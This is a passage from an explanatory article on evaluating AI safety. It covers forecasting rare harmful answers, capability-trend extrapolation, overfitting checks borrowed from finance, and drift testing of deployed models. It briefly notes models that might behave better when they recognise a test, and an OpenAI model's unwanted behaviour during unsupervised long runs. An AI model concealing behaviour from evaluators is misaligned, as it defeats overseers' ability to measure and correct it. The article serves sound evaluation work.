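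For example, suppose that the most dangerous question in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third, to 6.1, the most dangerous question in 10,000 should produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts. If the trend continues, the most dangerous in 100,000 should do so about once in 60. The developer could therefore forecast a serious weakness before seeing any harmful answers.

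Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the probabilities instead of only the highest ones.

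The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, which implies that the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so some of these errors may matter little in practice. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any question would succeed more than half the time.

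The method works only if later questions resemble the ones tested, and they may not, because attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. For a new kind of use, a developer may learn more from a limited release. In July 2026, OpenAI reported unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the behaviour, but staff noticed it during limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen and strengthened the safeguards before restoring it.

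### Average results and single failures

The comparison with holding periods doesn't apply when a single failure can cause serious harm. Good years can make up for bad ones in an investor's return, which is why a steady advantage becomes easier to see over longer holding periods. But if a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, its next 10,000 harmless answers don't make up for the harm.

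More use therefore makes the average failure rate easier to estimate. The chance of at least one failure also rises, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts, even though the model is no less safe on each use.

Failures tend to occur together, so a calculation that treats them as independent can overestimate the chance of at least one. In *TAF-MED*, 71.6% of conversations contained unsafe guidance, compared with the 87% expected if the three replies had failed independently at the reported rates. The actual figure is still well above the rate for any single reply. Unsafe guidance became less common between the second and third replies, but that doesn't help a user who has already followed unsafe guidance in the second.

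Which figure matters depends on the harm. For needless refusals or mild flattery, users usually care about the average rate. For an agent that can delete a company's records, the chance of even one failure may matter more. Investors who borrow heavily face a similar risk, because one crash can wipe them out before the market recovers.

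## Progress trends fitted to different periods

A growth rate fitted to a series of AI models is the closest AI equivalent of a backtest on a chosen sub-period. Someone picks a start date, fits a line to the models released since then and extends it into the future. The best-known trends of this kind measure capability rather than safety. METR (2026), a research non-profit, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without trying to assess its alignment, meaning whether the model's goals and conduct match what people intend. Capability trends still inform safety decisions because they suggest how long developers and governments have to prepare safeguards.

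### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on each task about six times and fits a curve:

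log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human working time in minutes, and METR estimates α and β for each model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂(t) = α/β. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Such a model would complete about 77% of 32-minute tasks and 23% of 512-minute ones.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are and has little to do with how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

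The horizons of successive leading models, plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, lie close to a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

### Three start dates

In January 2026, METR published new estimates after enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228. It gave doubling times for three periods, all ending in late 2025. The table adds the growth factor each doubling time implies over one year, 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

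| Models included | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth in a year, old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 109 days | 10 times |

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 makes the forecast for one year ahead almost five times as high on the new tasks and nearly three times as high on the old ones. Changing the tasks while keeping the 2024 start date changes the forecast by a factor of only 1.7, so the dates matter more than the tasks here. METR never ran its three oldest models on the new tasks and used their old estimates in both trends, so the identical figures for the full period are less reassuring than they look.

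The new tasks made the later trends steeper by changing the estimates at both ends. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. After another year of growth, the best horizon would be about 19 hours on the trend since 2019, 37 hours on the trend since 2023 and 93 hours on the trend since 2024. A government that wanted new rules in place before models could do a 40-hour task would have about 19 months on the slowest trend and eight and a half on the fastest.

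In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend, the slowest of the three. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extrapolating the three trends from Opus 4.5 to the release of Opus 4.6 gives about 7, 8 and 10 hours, all inside the interval, so this one model couldn't show which trend was right.

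Later measurements have not settled the question either. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January doubling times may need some revision. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even on the slowest trend, the best models would have passed 16 hours by about October. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

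### Real acceleration or a short window

Progress may really have sped up, in which case the early years are a poor guide to the next one, like data from an earlier market regime. Or the recent window may be too short to give a dependable slope. The standard error of a fitted slope is:

standard error = s / (d√n)

where s is the typical scatter of the models around the line, d is the standard deviation of their release dates and n is the number of models. Cutting a seven-year window to two years divides d by 3.5. If releases are evenly spaced, it also divides √n by about 1.9, so the error becomes about 6.5 times as large. Releases have in fact become more frequent, which makes the penalty smaller.

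For models from 2023 onward, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time on the new tasks is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. The interval on the old tasks, 129 to 211 days, includes it. METR computed these intervals by resampling the tasks and runs but not the models, so they leave out some of the uncertainty that matters most in a short window, where one unusually good or bad model can change the slope of the trend line.

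The end date matters too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the part of 2025 before late August. METR's figure for models from 2024 onward, using the old tasks and a few more months of releases, was 109 days, although a single line through both years would be expected to give a figure between the other two. The additional models or a different fitting method must account for the gap.

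The best evidence for a real acceleration comes from *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. Assuming a constant rate of progress since 2023 gave clearly worse predictions than assuming acceleration on three measures: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests and Epoch AI's own general index. The fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the suspected change.

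Epoch AI also checked whether its choice of curve depended on any single model. It left out one observation at a time and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The analysis is good evidence against extending the 2019 trend, but it gives little reason to prefer 89 days to 131. It also mostly covers programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained models heavily.

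The curve that did best overall had separate lines for models that reason at length and for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Fitting a single line across such a jump treats it as continuing growth. Suppose horizons double three times a year, or every 122 days, with a one-off jump of one extra doubling in the middle of a two-year window. The fitted line will then show 3.75 doublings a year, or one every 97 days. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, near the middle of METR's shortest window, so the 89-day doubling time for that window may be too short.

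With few models, it is hard to tell a jump in capabilities from a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew a METR graph of the capabilities of Anthropic's models using different subsets of them, such as only the public models or only the largest. A jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted quite well. METR's assessment had rejected a jump without a change in slope.

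A trend fitted to the best model available at each date can also hide differences between companies. In a LessWrong comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist argues that progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled, and they then took the lead. If both companies gained once from the same change in training, forecasters shouldn't treat the second speed-up as a sign that a third is coming.

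### Errors in the human times

A time horizon also depends on how accurately METR knows how long its tasks take humans. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster. This could change the slope, but it has not been tested.

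Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in METR's data on 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

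The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. That range includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which come early in the windows that start in 2023 and 2024. Errors near either end of a fitted line change its slope most when the line covers a short period, so the recent doubling times are more sensitive to these errors than the long-run one.

The acceleration may still be real. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore fairly represent progress on its tasks even where its estimates in minutes are misleading.

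### Testing when a break began

Anyone who searches a noisy record for the date when progress sped up will find one, even if the pace never changed. The best of several backtest windows looks too good for the same reason. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, took more care over this than most. They tested how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research on eight tasks, with a separate AI agent writing the code. Their main measure was the compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that reaches a human expert's score with half the computing time.

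Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break at an unknown date and found one at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (p < 0.001). The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months after it. The 95% interval for the recent doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months. To calculate it, they resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and re-estimated the break date each time, so the interval includes uncertainty about the date. At those rates, the multiplier would grow between 5-fold and more than 130-fold in a year.

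In the same experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant break (p = 0.12) on a second measure, which compared only the models' final scores with the expert's and ignored how quickly the models reached them. Final performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both results can be right, because if scores improve slowly late in an experiment, a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score much sooner. Checking the break date protects against a lucky choice of window, but it can't show which measure a forecaster should extend.

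### A sudden change in OpenAI's training results

The sharpest recent change in trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast, though the later line covers less than a year.

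Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, which makes the later fall look more dramatic.

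Techkoll also reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's newer capability index has a matching break. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, a skill that raises benchmark scores but hardly affects loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, greatly increased capability while barely changing loss. A forecaster who looked only at loss would therefore have missed much of the progress from reasoning models.

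OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research it had accumulated all at once. If so, progress was unusually slow before February and only temporarily fast afterward, so neither rate would be a good forecast. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that others need to rule it out.

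The choice of rate could soon matter in practice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set shared limits based partly on loss. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the next limit were 0.05 below the current loss, safety researchers would have about 27 months to prepare at OpenAI's earlier rate and less than four months at its recent one.

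## Test designs that cover more than one window

Researchers can often find out how much a result depends on its test window, either from data they already have or from a few extra runs. Several of the methods come from finance and need little change to work on AI tests. Even with these methods, nobody could have learned from OpenAI's older models that its training loss would start to fall seven times as fast in 2026.

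### Rolling tests

In a rolling test, a researcher chooses and tests a strategy again at each of several successive dates. With twenty years of prices, she might find the best settings for a moving-average rule on years 1 to 5 and test them on year 6. She then moves both periods forward a year, choosing on years 2 to 6 and testing on year 7, and continues until she has tested on year 20. This gives her fifteen test years, each later than the data used to choose its settings.

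The yearly results show whether the strategy worked throughout, only in a few years, or less and less over time. Li and colleagues used rolling windows to re-test trading agents. A company could do the same with a jailbreak filter by tuning it on attacks collected up to March, testing it on April's attacks, then adding those to the tuning data and testing on May's. The company would learn how well the filter keeps up with new attacks, which it can't learn by testing only on old ones.

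The researcher can't use her first five years as test data, and each later test covers only one year. A one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1, so only the pattern over many years means much. She could also run rolling tests on a hundred strategies and publish only the best. Bailey and colleagues object to held-back data in general because the method doesn't account for the number of tries. They also point out that readers can't know whether a researcher with the full record ignored the held-back part. They praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the next six months of prices. AI testers can do something similar by fixing the model and the scoring rules before they collect the questions.

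### The probability of backtest overfitting

The same four researchers devised another test, which measures how often the best strategy on half of a record is mediocre on the other half. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) describes the steps. The researcher cuts the record into equal blocks, chooses half of them, and finds the strategy that did best on those blocks. She then ranks that strategy against all the others on the remaining blocks, and repeats the process for every possible choice of half the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks at or below the middle. There are six possible splits with four blocks and 12,870 with sixteen.

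Suppose that a company has three safeguards against jailbreaks and has measured the percentage of attacks that each one blocked in four months.

| Safeguard | January | February | March | April | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 96 | 84 | 89 | 92.0 |
| B | 93 | 92 | 92 | 94 | 92.8 |
| C | 87 | 90 | 97 | 93 | 91.8 |

The six splits give these results:

| Months used to choose | Winner and its score | Winner's score in the other months | Winner's rank there |
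|---|---|---|---|
| January, February | A, 97.5 | 86.5 | 3rd |
| January, March | B, 92.5 | 93.0 | 1st |
| January, April | A, 94.0 | 90.0 | 3rd |
| February, March | C, 93.5 | 90.0 | 3rd |
| February, April | B, 93.0 | 92.5 | 1st |
| March, April | C, 95.0 | 88.5 | 3rd |

The winner came last in four of the six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 67%. That probability would also average 67% for three equally good safeguards whose scores differed only by luck, because second place counts as a failure. Picking the top scorer from two months of data is therefore no better here than picking one at random. A company that had tested only in January and February would have chosen A and then seen A's block rate fall by 11 points.

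The 67% measures how unreliable this way of choosing is, not how well the safeguards work. B may still be a sensible choice, since it has the highest average and hardly varies. The figure is also rough because all six splits reuse the same four months.

The calculation takes almost no work once the scores exist, but it needs scores for every candidate, including those the company abandoned. It also ignores the order of the months, so it can't distinguish a steady decline from random variation.

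### Leakage, search and known positives

Gençay used this measure and several others to judge trading strategies invented by language models. The models could combine only approved components, none of which used future prices, and the system recorded every strategy they tried. For American shares, the models searched on data from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay kept 2022 to 2025 for the final test.

Gençay calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio to allow for the number of tries. Despite its name, this is roughly the level of confidence that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the best ratio that luck would produce among all the recorded tries. Gençay required at least 0.95.

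GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, which brought the number of recorded tries to 102. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the search period, against 1.15 for buy-and-hold. With that many tries, luck alone should have produced a best ratio of about 1.21, so the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86 and it failed the test. In the later period, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it earned 4.7% in four years while buy-and-hold earned 40.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better in the same experiment.

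The probability of backtest overfitting for the GPT-4.1 search was only 1%, too low to indicate a problem. Gençay explains that most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its rank even after it stopped making a profit. A simpler reason is that Gençay calculated the 1% from blocks of the search period, so it could not reflect anything that changed after 2021.

In another experiment, Gençay deliberately gave a trading rule the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated ratio was 1.00, the maximum. Correcting for the number of tries can't expose such leakage, and neither can testing on new dates, because the rule receives the next day's returns on those dates too. The only remedy is to control what information the strategy receives. Similarly, a model that has memorised a set of test questions can do well on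 them in any month.

Gençay also checked whether sound investments could pass the test, since a test that rejects everything is useless. This experiment used 39 funds that held shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with a later period of nine years. Holding a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.53), and holding all 39 funds equally had a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). Both passed because their intervals excluded zero. The ratio for GPT-4.1's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23, and this time an 80% probability of overfitting had indicated the risk beforehand.

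These cases were easy to pass because most markets rose strongly from 2017 to 2025, so they don't show that the test would recognise a skilful timing strategy. In five smaller searches on American shares, GPT-4.1 arrived at the same kind of strategy each time. All five winning strategies earned 26–33% in the later period, but none passed the test. A four-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so a strategy with a real but moderate advantage will usually fail. Gençay accepts that failing means there is too little evidence, not that the strategy is worthless.

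### Looking at the results every day

A p-value assumes that the researcher looks at the result once. Someone who monitors a strategy or a deployed model looks repeatedly and acts when the result seems clear, so noise has many chances to produce a false positive. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, simulated 3,000 market histories in which none of 24 trading rules had any advantage. An ordinary test, repeated as the data came in, gave a false positive for at least one rule in 94.5% of the histories.

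Their alternative, called Promote, works like a series of bets, and an AI example may be the easiest way to see how. Suppose that a company says its model gives harmful answers to at most 1% of test requests. A tester starts with one point. After each answer, she multiplies her points by 3 if the answer was harmful and by 97/99 if it was safe. If the true rate is 1%, she can expect neither to gain nor to lose:

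0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1

By Ville's inequality, the chance that her points ever reach 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long she continues. So she can check after every answer and reject the company's figure as soon as she has 20 points. If the true rate is 3%, reaching 20 points typically takes a few hundred answers.

Promote uses daily returns after trading costs instead of answers. The rules also share one limit on error, so with 24 rules each needs 24 × 20, or 480, points. Promote approved no worthless rule in any of the 3,000 histories. When Benhamou and colleagues gave one rule a real advantage of about 14% a year before costs, Promote detected it 70% of the time, but the median detection took 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. On real prices from 2015 to 2026, it approved none of the 24 rules.

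AI testers can collect hundreds of answers in minutes, so the wait would matter much less to them, although they can learn nothing about other days from a single day's answers. A more serious problem is that the method is slow to detect a new fault after a long good record. After 1,000 straight safe answers, the tester has about a billionth of a point, and a model that suddenly went wrong would have to give 22 harmful answers in a row before she reached 20 points. She could start again with one point every month, but Benhamou and colleagues require each restart to count as a new test with its own share of the error budget.

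### Measuring the noise and the smallest detectable change

In October 2026, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan) described a three-step way to check an AI test before trusting it to detect drift.

The first design is a null test. Kaplan put every question to every version of a model twice and compared the two sets of answers. Across 40 versions, the gap on questions about self-interest was typically about 3 points and was statistically significant in only two cases, as expected by chance.

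The second design is to create drift of known strength, which Kaplan did by varying the share of harmful medical advice in a model's training data. Kaplan always compared the model with a copy trained only on correct advice, because extra training can change a model's behaviour even when the content is harmless.

The last step is to state the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. With 30 underlying questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a fall in refusals from 90% to 80% could easily be reported as "no significant change". Halving the smallest detectable change requires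 four times as many questions.

A precise test can still miss a large change if it covers only one setting. Here, reasoning hid the effects of the harmful training. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B scored 30 points worse on self-interest with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points worse with it on. In another run, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan recommends testing such models with reasoning both on and off.

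Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, the combined score for seven traits did not change significantly, although the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

A null test that takes both samples from one server can't detect differences between servers, and the same unmodified model's scores differed by up to 3 points from one server to another. Testers who plan to compare a commercial model in March and June can't choose the server, so they should spread their null test over several days. The method also doesn't work on a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, but Kaplan did not study deliberate concealment.

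The null test requires twice as many answers, which is usually feasible. Creating known drift is harder for outsiders, because they can't retrain a company's model. They could try a cruder version, such as adding an instruction that makes the model more lenient and checking that their test detects the change.

### Fixed questions and fresh ones

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update of a deployed system on both a fixed set of questions and a new set that reflects changed conditions. They did not test this proposal in an experiment, but the statistics support it.

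Reusing the same questions makes it easier to detect change than writing new ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 400 harmful requests. If testers write 400 new requests for the next round, the difference between the two rounds has a standard error of 2.1 points. If they reuse the same 400 and 6.6% of the outcomes switch at random, the standard error is 1.3 points. They would need about 2.7 times as many requests to match that precision with new ones.

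But a model may learn the fixed requests, and the requests people make change over time. Suppose the March and June versions of a model both refuse 95% of the fixed requests, but the June version refuses only 85% of a fresh set. Either the fresh requests are harder or the June version is worse at handling new ones. Testers can find out which by giving the fresh set to the March version too. If it also refuses 85%, the fresh requests are harder. If it refuses 93%, the model has got worse in a way that the fixed set did not show.

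Abbas and colleagues also suggest measuring drift simply, as the share of requests that get a different type of outcome after an update, such as a refusal instead of an answer. Testers can use this measure, a form of churn, to find which cases to inspect. It doesn't detect changes within the same type of outcome, such as when a model still answers a medical question but now answers it wrongly.

All of these comparisons require good records. Testers should record the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the judge model and the date given in the prompt. Changing that date can switch individual answers between right and wrong, so testers should hold it constant when comparing two versions and vary it when they want to learn how a model behaves in ordinary use. They should also keep every answer, so that if the judge model changes, they can grade the old and new answers with the same judge.

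### What developers report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a report should give the exact version tested and whether it was the one released, the active safeguards, the margin of error, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. It should also state how long staff had to consider the results before release, and how performance might improve over the next three to six months. The standard's checklist does not include the date of the run or the date in the prompt.

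Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard, which they had helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and came out before the standard did. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. For instance, none included an example question or clearly stated what result would have changed its conclusion.

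The record was worse for any single test. Anthropic's report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Missing details can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology skills test in which the model picks one answer. The test's designers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

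*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, from all kinds of AI tests, not only safety tests. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Many of the records came from leaderboards and other secondary sources, so a setting that a company stated only in its own report could count as missing. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result, so most results have never had a published check by anyone else. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, although some of those gaps will be noise.

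Governments have also started to issue guidance. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform. The American standards agency NIST invited comments until March 2026 on draft practices for automated tests.

### Practical obstacles

Testers can cover more windows without collecting more answers by spreading the same number of questions over several windows. The larger expense is writing fresh questions and paying people to check the grading. A company that updates its model every week could run a small fixed set of questions each time and save the full design for major releases, or for when results on the small set change.

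Companies also withdraw old models, after which nobody can run them on new questions. Testers can reduce this problem by running the new questions on the old model before it is withdrawn. They can also include an open model in every round. Its files never change, so any change in its score must come from the questions, the judge or the software. ChatGPT-4o served as a similar check in the retest of ChatGPT-5, but a less reliable one, because OpenAI could have changed it.

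A fixed set of private questions is harder to protect, because testers normally have to send the questions to a commercial model's developer in every round. They could replace a quarter of the questions each time, so that neighbouring rounds still share most of them. Reed and colleagues suggest that published reports include a single example question with the dangerous details removed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to an independent body, which can then confirm publicly that the testing was sound.

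The hardest problem is that windows may be too few or too alike. In Gençay's follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a hundred recorded strategies amounted to six to eight independent ones. If that were also true of the 102 tries in the earlier experiment and their spread stayed the same, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck would be about 0.66 instead of 1.21. The strategy that later collapsed would then have passed, with a deflated ratio of about 0.99. Counting all 102 tries as independent is too strict in theory, but in this case it gave the better answer.

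Similar tries can also make a test too lenient. The test's threshold is the ratio that luck could explain, which depends on the number of tries and how widely their scores vary. A mediocre copy of an earlier strategy raises the threshold by adding a try, but lowers it by more by reducing the variation. Adding such copies to a search could therefore make its best strategy look more convincing. Gençay proposes a threshold that can rise but never fall as tries are added.

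AI testers face a similar risk if they count ten nearly identical days as ten windows, because the calculated margin of error will be too small. Before counting windows, testers have to decide which kind of change they want the result to hold under.

### What to look for beside a safety result

- The exact model version, whether it is the one people use, and whether testers reached it through the API or the public product.
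- The dates of the test and the date in the prompt.
- The main settings, including reasoning, temperature, standing instructions, filters and the number of attempts per question.
- The number of independent questions, their age, and which of them the testers had used before.
- The judge model, and how often people agreed with its grades.
- The margin of error and what it covers: only the choice of questions, or also different days, versions and judges.
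- For a claim of "no change", the result of a null test and the smallest change that the test would probably have detected.
- How many models, settings and test runs the developer tried before publishing this result.
- The longest conversation or task in the test.
- Which later changes to the model or its safeguards would require a new test.
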